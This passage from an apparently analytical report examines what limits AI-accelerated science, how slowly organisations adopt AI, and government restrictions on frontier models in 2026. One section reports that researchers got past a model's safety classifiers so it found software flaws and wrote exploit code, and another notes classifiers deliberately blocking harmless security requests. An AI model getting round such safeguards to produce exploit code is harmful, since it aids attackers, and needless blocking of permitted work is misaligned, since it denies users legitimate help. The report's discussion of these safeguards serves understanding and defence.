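To see what such speed-ups do to a whole project, Hebenstreit and colleagues imagine a three-year PhD with 24 months of mental work and 12 months in the laboratory. Three of the laboratory months consist of waiting for something biological, such as cells growing, and no technology shortens them. The rest is the familiar arithmetic for stages in sequence. The project would take this many months:

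| | Laboratory work as before | Laboratory work 2 times as fast | Laboratory work 25 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental work as before | 36 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Mental work 2 times as fast | 24 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Mental work 100 times as fast | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

AI that does only the thinking makes this project about three times as fast, however well it thinks. Adding fast robots makes the project ten times as fast, and the three months of waiting then take up 83% of the shortened project. The speedup depends heavily on how much of the laboratory time is waiting. If all 12 laboratory months were waiting, as when researchers follow patients for a year, nothing could make the project more than three times as fast.

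The tenfold figure is too optimistic in one respect, because Hebenstreit and colleagues count ethics approval and publication as mental work. Making these 100 times as fast would cut a 17-week review to little more than a day, which would require cooperation from journals as well as better AI. The figure may be too low in another respect, because it is based on researchers continuing to do the same experiments and so leaves out any AI that makes some of them unnecessary.

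They also surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers about projects the researchers had led, which took six years on average. Seven of the eight thought the higher speed-ups were overestimates for carrying out experiments, and seven thought so for forming hypotheses. About half found these speed-ups plausible for ethics approval and for writing papers.

All eight respondents to the survey do work that depends on experiments, but they also all rated the scientific community's ability to assimilate new tools as at least a moderate bottleneck, and six called it major or crucial. Most considered the need for humans to set the direction of research a minor or insignificant limit. Eight people are too few to settle the question, and they answered before the agents of 2026 existed.

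### What reasoning can't supply

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, approaches the problem from the other end. He imagines that AI outperforms people, at lower cost, in almost all the scientific work that needs only a computer, and asks what would limit science then. He expects four things to become scarce:

- Selection, or deciding which questions and proposals deserve further work.
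- Physical access to experiments, instruments and observations.
- Validation, or working out which claims the evidence supports.
- Institutional choice, or deciding whether to act on a claim and who answers for the consequences.

He gives the example of a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. Agents propose 10,000 compositions, and simulations reduce these to 40. The programme chooses six to make, but the instrument schedule has room for only two.

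DeBardeleben raises a serious objection to his own argument. Selection and validation consist largely of reasoning, so capable agents should make them easier too. He replies that a limit remains wherever a task depends on something reasoning cannot supply, such as a measurement nobody has made or authority that must come from an institution.

This reply is convincing for physical access and institutional choice, but it concedes much of the other two. An agent that chose its two measurements well enough might find the right material. DeBardeleben does warn that candidates that each look good on their own may share a mistaken assumption, so he wants facilities to reserve some capacity for experiments that could prove the whole programme wrong.

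Protein design shows how much better selection can reduce laboratory testing. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how Claude designed minibinders, small proteins that attach to a target protein, as many medicines do. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets, and 22% to 35% of its designs worked. Anthropic says 10% to 15% is typical. At these rates, a laboratory would need to test three to five designs for each one that works, instead of seven to ten. However, the typical rate comes from other targets, so the comparison may not be fair.

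Two outside companies made and tested the proteins, which still takes weeks. Claude's skill reduced the number of tests needed for each success, but did not remove the need for testing.

### The measurements behind AlphaFold

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold looks like the best counterexample to DeBardeleben. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months. King (2026) notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that a database now offers AlphaFold's predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

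AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had measured and, over decades, deposited in a shared archive called the Protein Data Bank. Ding (2026), in *Scaling Science*, points out that the archive uses a standard format and that experts check what goes into it.

King also credits databases of protein sequences and the methods for lining up related ones. If two positions in a protein tend to change together from species to species, they probably touch when the protein folds. The sequences can therefore give clues about the protein's shape, but only if researchers have collected enough sequences.

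Researchers had also stated the protein folding problem unusually well. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) emphasises CASP, a recurring competition in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Everyone could see what counted as success and who was getting closer. In this respect, protein folding resembled the mathematics problems that agents solved in 2026.

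AlphaFold's rivals could use the same archive and enter the same competition. The shared data made the breakthrough possible, but AlphaFold did so much better than the others because it used a better method. This fits the pattern among inventors, where access mattered most to those with the ability to use it.

AlphaFold-style predictions are less reliable where measurements are scarce. Antibodies recognise their targets with flexible loops that vary greatly from one antibody to the next, and Ding reports that the training data contain too few of them. Large collections of antibody sequences often don't record what each antibody binds to or how strongly. Flexible loops would probably be harder to predict anyway, so this isn't a clean test of the effect of data.

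### Results in the drawer

Some of the missing data exist but haven't been published. Scientists tend to publish the experiments that worked and leave out the failures, the exploratory trials and the results they couldn't explain. A model trained on published papers learns little about what doesn't work. Published results may also come out long after other researchers could have used them.

In one study that Ding cites, a model was trained on a laboratory's old records of attempts to make new materials, including the failures. The conditions it recommended succeeded 89% of the time, against 78% for conditions chosen by human experts. This shows that such records can be useful, but measuring how much the failures contributed would require comparing the model with one trained only on the successes.

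Other gaps require new measurements, but a well-designed experiment can produce a great many of them. One project made about 776,000 measurements of how stable different proteins are when folded, all under consistent conditions. Another collected chemical data on about two million RNA sequences.

Channing and Ghosh blame much of the shortage on institutions. Researchers keep data in private formats, funders don't insist on common standards, and universities rarely promote anyone for tidying a dataset. People could in principle change these decisions, and the opening of the Landsat satellite archive shows how much research can follow. But old data is of limited use if nobody wrote down how the instrument was set up. DeBardeleben argues that a large archive with poor records can be worth less than a small one with clear origins.

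Governments have begun to treat scientific data as a resource for AI. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order. The order told the US Department of Energy, which oversees Los Alamos and 16 other national laboratories, to build a platform that connects federal scientific datasets with supercomputers and AI agents. It also called for a review of which government laboratories could carry out experiments under AI direction. Because much of the data is sensitive, users have to pass security checks to access it.

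The programme is close to what DeBardeleben recommends. He thinks national laboratories will matter more as reasoning gets cheaper, because they have instruments, protected data and public authority that other organisations can't easily copy. He works at a national laboratory, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but it follows from his premise. He also accepts that the laboratories lose their advantage in work that needs only a computer and public information.

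### Laboratories that run themselves

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. King traces the idea to two machines he helped build, Adam and Eve. Adam studied the functions of genes in yeast and, by his account, was the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own cycle of hypotheses and experiments. Eve later used a similar approach to screen possible drugs.

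Hebenstreit and colleagues report that a protein-engineering project using an AI system took six months, including time spent on shipping, compared with six to twelve months for conventional work. The system's developers thought that better planning could have cut the six months to two, and that continuous operation could cut them to one or two weeks in the best case. If the developers are right, the AI could already have worked at least ten times as fast without the logistical delays.

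Robots help less with other delays. They can work through the night and handle many samples at once, but they can't make cells divide faster. Scientists who work remotely with automated laboratories report that faults are hard to fix. They also find it hard to change direction halfway through a project, as academic researchers often do. The equipment is expensive, and a small project may not justify the cost of setting it up.

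DeBardeleben expects these laboratories to be most useful where samples, procedures and instruments can be standardised. A robot can mix a thousand battery fluids, for example. The laboratories are less useful for research that depends on time on a large machine, a field expedition or a rare observation, such as a supernova that astronomers can't observe again if they miss it.

### From a compound to a medicine

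Drug development combines fast and slow stages. The best-known example is ISM001-055, which Insilico Medicine used AI to design for pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Channing and Ghosh call it the first fully AI-designed drug to reach phase II trials with positive results. A phase II trial tests whether a drug seems to work in a limited number of patients. Larger phase III trials normally have to confirm the result before a regulator approves the drug.

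Channing and Ghosh also write that Insilico developed the drug in under 18 months, at about a tenth of the usual cost. The 18 months cover only the first part of the work. Hebenstreit and colleagues explain that the company reported taking that long to get from the start of the project to a preclinical candidate, the compound that enters safety tests before anyone tries it in people. Getting that far usually takes at least five to six years.

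Suppose that finding a compound normally takes five and a half years, and that safety tests, trials and approval take another eight. (The eight years are an assumption, since the time varies a great deal between drugs.) Insilico's speed would reduce the total from 13.5 years to 9.5, making the whole process 1.4 times as fast. An AI that found the compound in an afternoon would reduce the total to eight years, and faster design couldn't reduce it any further.

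Better drug design could still increase the number of new medicines, because most drugs that enter trials fail. If one in ten succeeds and AI raises that to one in five, the same number of trials will produce twice as many medicines, even if each trial takes as long as before. A drug with a large effect also needs a smaller trial to prove it, as Amodei argues. Measuring whether AI is improving the success rate, however, requires results from many drugs rather than one promising candidate, and those results will take years.

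The other success that Channing and Ghosh mention went much faster. BenevolentAI used AI to identify baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19, and the US regulator authorised that use within a year. AI contributed a good idea, and nearly everything else was already in place. A factory was making the drug and much was already known about its safety, while the pandemic supplied plenty of patients for trials and gave regulators a reason to hurry.

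### The enzyme system in Copenhagen

A dispute in the autumn of 2026 involved both unpublished data and missing experiments. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. It also introduced the company's own biology laboratory, which Anthropic says it had to build to work this way.

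Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes a 21-hour search by about 950 Claude agents. The agents collected over 200,000 examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, picked out 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote reports on 20 for people to read. One of the systems had a known enzyme, a partner gene beside it, and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. Scientists also first noticed CRISPR as a strange set of repeats.

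Anthropic's scientists then tested the system in the laboratory. When the virus infected bacteria, the repeats produced distinct short RNA molecules, which suggests that they do something, though nobody knows what. The scientists haven't shown that the enzyme is active, let alone that the system can edit genes.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than one. The team, which had found them in very large viruses known as jumbo phages, called them "jumbotrons". It hadn't published the work. But it had shared unpublished information with Claude, which it regularly used to write code and draft manuscripts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). Mestre worried that this information had helped to train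 later models.

Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations. Mestre says he can't prove that Anthropic used his work, and he doesn't accuse the company of taking it deliberately. According to Recul, Mestre thinks it more likely that existing knowledge and human guidance played a larger part than Anthropic suggested.

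Anthropic says that its scientists contributed only the first prompt and the laboratory work. Its technical report says that the search ran without human intervention, but that afterwards "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". Amodei said the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude". These statements leave room for some human guidance after the search, and the public evidence doesn't establish how much there was before it.

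If Mestre's first worry was justified, the agents succeeded partly because of another team's data. If Anthropic is right, the agents took less than a day to find something in existing DNA sequences that specialists knew about but hadn't published. In that case, lacking access to the Copenhagen team's work didn't hold the agents back, though it may have held back other scientists.

Some biologists think the argument over who was first overlooks the harder part of the work. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports a widely shared post by the biologist Lucas Harrington, who wrote that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often easy and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The agents were very fast at finding such clusters, and narrowing 200,000 enzymes to 20 is useful. Working out what a cluster does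 depends on experiments with living bacteria and viruses. Claude can suggest what to try, but people still do the laboratory work.

Mestre has said he will stop using Claude altogether. If other scientists do the same, those with the most valuable unpublished data will work without some of the agents best able to analyse it.

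## How quickly do organisations put capable AI to use?

Most office work involves no cells, animals or patients, so an organisation could in principle hand it to an agent as soon as the agent is good enough. To measure how far organisations lag behind this, researchers have to estimate both what AI could do and what people do with it, and both estimates are rough.

### 94% feasible, 33% covered

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a measure called observed exposure, which estimates how much of an occupation's work people do with its model Claude. The measure uses a database of the tasks that make up about 800 US occupations. A task counts as covered if a 2023 study by Eloundou and co-authors judged that a large language model, the kind of system behind Claude and ChatGPT, could make it at least twice as fast, and if enough people use Claude for it at work, according to Anthropic's own records.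 A covered task counts in full if Claude does it automatically and half if Claude only helps a person. Anthropic then averages the tasks in each occupation, weighting each by the time it takes.

Suppose a programmer spends 50% of her time on code that Claude now writes by itself, 30% on debugging with Claude's help, and 20% in meetings with clients. Her job's exposure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0, or 65%.

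In computing and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks were feasible for AI and Claude covered 33%. Tasks that Claude helps with but doesn't automate get half weight, which makes people's use of AI look smaller than it is, because 33% could mean that Claude automates a third of the work or that it helps with two thirds. The 33% also leaves out use of ChatGPT and other rival products. A task counts as feasible if AI could save time on it, even if AI couldn't do all of it. The feasibility estimates also reflect the models of early 2023. Updating them could hardly raise the 94% in computing, but would probably raise the feasible share in other occupations and so widen the gap between feasibility and use there.

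Anthropic gives the example of authorising drug refills and sending prescription details to pharmacies. Eloundou and co-authors rated this task fully feasible, and Anthropic agrees, but it has never seen Claude do it. Anthropic suggests that legal limits and the need for special software or human checks can keep AI out of such tasks, and that in other cases the models aren't good enough.

Expected changes in employment seem more closely related to AI use than to feasibility. For every 10 points of observed exposure, US government statisticians' forecast of an occupation's employment growth between 2024 and 2034 is 0.6 percentage points lower. The feasibility ratings alone show no such link. These are forecasts, however, and Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers.

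Coverage has been growing. According to SaaStr, a site about the software business, Claude helped with at least a quarter of the tasks in 36% of occupations in January 2025 and in 49% by November. Anthropic (2026) added a survey of users to its June report on how people use Claude. Respondents said that AI could do more of their work than observed exposure suggests, and over 35% expected it to be able to do most of their work within a year. They are probably keener on Claude than their colleagues, but they also know about the work they do with other companies' models.

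### Seven times the reasoning

OpenAI uses "capability overhang" to mean the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them. Its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) measures this gap by counting reasoning tokens, the fragments of text a model produces while working on a problem before it answers. Harder questions usually take more tokens. Among subscribers to the same $20-a-month plan, a heavy user (at the 95th percentile) used seven times as many as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times as many as the typical subscriber.

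Everyone on that plan can use the same models, so a lack of access to them doesn't explain the gap. OpenAI says typical users lack "agency", the ability and incentive to use AI for real work. Even among active users at companies that pay for ChatGPT, 19% had never used its data analysis feature and 14% had never used a reasoning model.

But reasoning tokens measure consumption, and somebody who has to ask a muddled question three times uses more of them than somebody who asks it well once. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that the figures don't show any effect on productivity, that OpenAI can't see what people do with rival models, and that the 19% may have no data to analyse. OpenAI also earns money when people use its products more, which its report doesn't discuss. The report cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those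 who used advanced features reported saving more time, but a worker whose job suits AI would both use it more and save more time with it.

OpenAI's measure also compares users with one another rather than with what the models can do, which OpenAI concedes makes it an imperfect proxy. The figures show that people given the same tool use it in very different amounts, but they don't measure how much the lighter users would gain from using it more.

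### A quarter of firms or most of the workforce?

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's page that reproduces the official figures, shows the share rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% in the survey period ending 1 November 2026.

Comparisons over longer periods are risky because the Bureau keeps changing its question. Until November 2025, it asked only about using AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% of firms said yes. It then asked about any business function. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an executive order made the Bureau replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The last result under the old wording was 24.6% and the first under the new one was 24.2%,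 so the change doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

Larger firms are more likely to use AI. Willison's averages over six surveys show that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use it, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) also reports that use in the spring ranged by industry from about 14% in retail to 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing.

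Other surveys give much higher numbers. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, compares three of them from late 2025. The table adds a figure from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the Census data:

| What the survey counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI (Census) | 18% |
| The same, with each firm counted in proportion to its employees (Census) | 32% |
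| Workers who use generative AI for work (household survey) | 41% |
| Share of workers whose firm uses AI (executive survey) | 78% |

What each survey counts explains some of the gap between 18% and 78%, but not most of it. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of the workers, so counting firms gives a much lower figure than counting workers. Allen thinks this explains much of the gap, but when the Census researchers weighted their own survey by employment, the figure rose by only 14 of the 60 points. Allen also mentions other possible causes. Executives may know more about what their firm does or feel pressure to say that it uses AI, and businesses answering the Census may still take the question to mean serious use.

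These surveys suggest that most use is shallow. Only 12% of workers used generative AI every day, and 57% of firms that had adopted AI used it in three business functions or fewer.

### Why executives see so little effect

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Even if all the firms without AI were among those nine in ten, about 86% of the firms with AI would still have reported no effect.

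The Census Bureau got a similar answer about jobs. In the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of businesses said AI hadn't changed their total employment, 2.3% said AI had increased it and 2.0% said AI had reduced it (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

These answers are less surprising in light of how little people used AI. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. In a well-known field study, which Brookings (2026) cites in a briefing on the spread of AI, a generative AI tool helped customer support workers resolve 15% more issues per hour. Someone who gained 15% for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week would get about 0.6% more done. No manager would notice that. (Hours of use are a poor guide to agents, though, since an agent can work all night after a minute's instructions.)

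The main contrary evidence comes from small businesses. Princeton Info's *Census Bureau* reports a Federal Reserve survey in which 71% of the small firms that used AI said it had increased their productivity. The owner of a small shop probably notices when an advert takes ten minutes instead of an hour, and may call that higher productivity even if the shop sells no more. An executive asked about a whole company applies a higher standard. Neither survey measured output, so we can't tell which group of managers judged more accurately.

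Yotzov and colleagues found that executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%. Their employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%.

### Rearranging the factory

Factories at first gained little from electricity, for a reason that might also delay the gains from AI. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines, which had to stand within reach of the belts. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor left this layout unchanged. Small motors on individual machines let owners arrange the machines in the order of the work, but only after they had redesigned the building, retrained the workers and scrapped equipment that still ran.

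An insurance company faces a similar choice today. If five people handle each claim in turn, it can give all five a chatbot and save each of them a few minutes. Or it can have an agent settle the simple claims from start to finish and leave the disputed ones to people. For the second option, it has to connect its records, decide who may approve a payment and who is responsible for a wrong one, and find new work for some of the five.

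Such changes can make a firm look less productive at first. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and ten of them spend a year reorganising the work around AI. Output falls to 90 while the number of workers stays the same, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The firm has also produced a better way of working, but the statistics usually don't count that as output. If the 100 workers then produce 115 units a year, measured productivity rises sharply, although part of the gain is a return on the year spent reorganising. Economists call this dip and rise the productivity J-curve. Brookings suggests that it may apply to AI and other technologies with uses across the whole economy.

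People can use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing technology. A firm that spends a year on a useless reorganisation also shows a dip in productivity, which looks the same as the dip from a useful one until the gains fail to arrive. So we need evidence that firms are reorganising and that reorganising helps.

Brookings reports that Canadian firms using AI said they had trained staff and developed new workflows. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 Anthropic customers that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces. The interviews can't establish that the reorganising caused the gains. A simulation study of staff at Slovakia's central bank estimated that moving people to the tasks where AI helps them most could raise output by more than 7%.

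If old habits slow firms down, young firms should adopt AI faster because they have less to undo. Yotzov and colleagues found more AI use at younger firms. In the Census data, firms with one to four employees also use AI slightly more than firms with five to nineteen.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares AI with tractors in the Washington Examiner's *The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace* (2026). Tractors spread through the American Wheat Belt in the late 1910s but took another two decades to reach the Corn Belt. Rinehart concludes that AI's effect will depend less on what models can do than on whether firms can rebuild their work around them. But his example suggests that adoption also depends at least partly on the technology itself. Early tractors suited only a few jobs, and Corn Belt farmers bought tractors once manufacturers had made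 cheaper and more versatile ones. Most of these farmers were probably right to wait until then.

Rinehart's evidence about firms is more convincing. In the business surveys he collected, managers repeatedly blamed slow adoption on poor and scattered data, computer systems that don't connect, and the difficulty of measuring results. The first two are failures of data access inside an organisation, and outside developers can't fix them by releasing a better model.

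Many small firms say in official surveys that AI is "not applicable" to their business. Some may be right, but Brookings takes these answers as a sign that firms struggle to find uses for AI, which is a lack of access to problems. A roofing company, unlike a mathematician, has no published list of open problems to give an agent.

### Faster than the tractor

AI adoption is not slow by historical standards. Tractors took two decades to spread from one farming region to the next. OpenAI counted 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in January 2026, a little over three years after its release. The share of American workers who use generative AI at work rose from 31% to 41% in the year to November 2025.

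The comparison makes AI adoption look somewhat faster than it is. A tractor cost a farmer a lot of money, whereas anyone with a phone can use ChatGPT for free, and surveys count a person who asks it one question at work as a user. A fairer comparison would match the first motor in a factory with the first chatbot in an office, and the later redesign of factories around motors with a redesign of offices around AI, whose form is not yet known.

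Revenue is a better test of serious use, because people rarely keep paying for things they don't value. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (roughly what they would take in over a year at their current rate) at $100 billion by July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Few companies have grown so fast at that size.

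These totals depend on the accounting. In September, news outlets reported annualised revenue of $70 billion for OpenAI. That number counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic's does, according to Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Two months are too few to tell whether demand is slowing, and some customers may have moved to a competitor. OpenAI also made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so its customers were paying less than it cost to run and develop what they used.

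AI revenue can grow rapidly while adoption remains shallow if a minority of customers does most of the buying. Allen suggests that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the enormous investment in AI. That spending would then be strong evidence of AI use in programming but weak evidence of its use at the roofing company.

AI is spreading quickly compared with other technologies, but slowly given how much it can do. Developers release stronger models every few months, while the share of firms using any AI rose by less than eight percentage points in a year.

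### Or is the AI just unreliable?

Organisations may hold back because the systems make too many mistakes. heise online complains that OpenAI doesn't consider this possibility, for which there is good evidence. Anthropic's *Economic Research* finds that Claude succeeds at most of the tasks people give it, but less often at tasks that would take a person longer. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic executive Kate Jensen told customers that enthusiasm for business agents in 2025 had been "mostly premature", and that many pilot projects had never reached everyday use. She called this "a failure of approach" rather than of effort, but she was introducing a new product at the time, and a manager who abandoned a pilot might say instead that the agent didn't work.

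Results on realistic tasks leave considerable doubt about how capable current AI is. OpenAI says that GPT-5.2, its leading model at the start of 2026, matched experts on about 70% of the tasks in GDPval, a test that professionals built from their own work. The best agent passed fewer than half of the linked assignments in the Continual Learning Exam, where one omission counts as failure.

Whether 70% is good enough depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a report takes an employee 60 minutes to write. An agent drafts it at once, the employee checks the draft, and if it is wrong she writes the report herself. If the check catches every error, the average report takes her this many minutes:

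| | Checking takes 15 minutes | Checking takes 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is right 70% of the time | 33 | 63 |
| Agent is right 95% of the time | 18 | 48 |

Suppose a worker takes an hour to write a report, and has to write it herself whenever the agent's version fails her check. If checking takes 15 minutes, an agent that succeeds 70% of the time saves her almost half her time. If checking takes 45 minutes, the same agent slows her down slightly, and even one that succeeds 95% of the time saves only a fifth. Raising the success rate from 70% to 95% saves 15 minutes per report, while cutting the check from 45 minutes to 15 saves 30. Programmers can run automatic tests on their code, which may be part of the reason they adopted agents early.

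Checking agents' work takes up people's time even at the companies that build the models. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that non-technical employees there would need half their working week just to read everything their agents write.

The calculation assumes that she notices every error. One missed error in a drug refill could harm a patient, which would far outweigh the time saved on a hundred correct refills. In such work, unreliability is a good reason not to use an agent, and it is part of the reason the legal limits exist.

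Unreliability explains other gaps less well. The 14% of ChatGPT's active business users who had never used a reasoning model can't have given up on it after bad results, though some may have heard that it wasn't worth the trouble. Two firms in the same industry that buy the same model get the same error rate on the same task, so if one uses it far more than the other, the difference must come from the firms or the tasks they choose.

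If unreliability is the main obstacle, adoption should speed up as models improve. In the Census figures, the share of firms using AI rose by about 0.4 percentage points a month between mid-November 2025 and early May 2026, and by about one point a month from then until early October. Models improved a great deal over the same period, which supports the view that unreliability is the main obstacle. But managers also had more time to finish their preparations and watch their competitors, which would have produced the same acceleration.

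The two explanations also overlap. A company can make an agent more reliable by giving it better access, as the experiments with private company facts showed. A manager who sees an agent fail in a pilot may blame the model when the cause is a missing document.

### Five thousand flaws to fix

AI clearly works in software security, but organisations still can't keep up. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026), a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, which means 4% were fixed.

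Reporting a software flaw doesn't protect anyone until the flaw is fixed. The maintainer has to confirm that it is real, change the code without breaking anything else and release an update, which users then have to install. Many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers. Like the laboratory that could test only twenty compounds a month, these volunteers gain nothing from a longer list of flaws, though an AI that ranked the flaws by danger would help them.

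The 4% may understate how many flaws have been fixed, because maintainers have had little time to act on recent reports and the ledger may not yet show every fix. Some flaws are also less urgent than others. Public records added more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. But the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). At that rate, attackers would exploit about 68 of the 4,866, though nobody can be sure in advance which ones.

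Microsoft has coped much better. It fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credits language models for the volume (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). Microsoft controls its own code, pays engineers to repair it and has a routine for sending updates to its customers. A volunteer who receives an equally good report has none of this. The comparison isn't exact, because the flaws and the models that found them differ, but Microsoft is clearly better able to act on what the models find.

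A slow response can also make a useful capability dangerous. If one company's AI can find a software flaw, a criminal with a similar model can probably find it too. Before such models existed, a flaw in old code might have gone unnoticed for twenty years, but now the code's maintainer may have to fix it before the next attacker looks for it.

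## Who may use the strongest models, and what may agents reach?

A criminal can try to find a software flaw before its maintainer does only if he can use a model good enough to find it. Anthropic worried about such misuse of Mythos, a model it announced in April 2026 and gave to only a handful of organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a wider release. Less than three months later, it released a model of the same class to the public.

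### Models that few people can use

The tightest restriction is not to release a model at all. Nobody outside OpenAI could use the model behind its 722 mathematical manuscripts. Outsiders still got the proofs, so the model had an impact without being released. But OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, and mathematicians with other problems couldn't try the model on them. Outsiders also can't measure how much a company uses an unreleased model.

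Other models go to selected users first. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on an index of model performance on 28 October 2026, when the public could not yet use it, as the testing company Artificial Analysis reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Anyone who relied on the top score that week would have overestimated what the public could do with AI.

A company can also release one model with two sets of permissions. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners, who use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that both are the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block risky requests. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that are probably harmless.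 A programmer who asks Fable to look for security flaws in her own code may therefore get no help, even though the model could provide it. Anthropic gives no figure for how often this happens.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Three days after the launch, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The order took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

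The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompt, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese one. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, the order withheld only what a determined attacker could get elsewhere.

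On 26 June, the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but only to a small group of partners. The government had asked for this limit after seeing what the models could do, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the wide release was due on 9 July.

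| Model | Who could use it in the meantime | Wait for general access |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos-class models | A handful of organisations | Under three months |
| Claude Fable 5, after its withdrawal | No customers | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | A small group of partners | 13 days |

Of these restrictions, only the withdrawal of Fable certainly reduced existing use, since customers' use of the model fell to zero. The other two delayed use that hadn't begun. Nobody appears to have published figures on how much work people lost in any of the three cases, and the loss depends on what else they could use. Suppose a team gets 10% more done with Fable than with Claude Opus 4.8, the model Anthropic's customers still had. Without Fable for 19 days, the team would lose about half a percent of a year's work. Under a permanent ban, it would lose the full 10%, and more if the banned models improved faster than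 the permitted ones.

Some users of GPT-5.6 lost mostly money, because they could still use the existing GPT-5.5 instead of Terra, the release's mid-sized model, which OpenAI describes as about as good at half the price. The American biochemists of 1914 had no such substitute for German research and went without it for years.

Fable also came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained to block the Amazon researchers' technique. It does so in over 99% of cases, but it also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier may be the more lasting restriction, but its effect on use is unknown.

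### A voluntary framework

Ten days before the government cut off Fable, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they gave it to "other trusted partners". The 30 days therefore end when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

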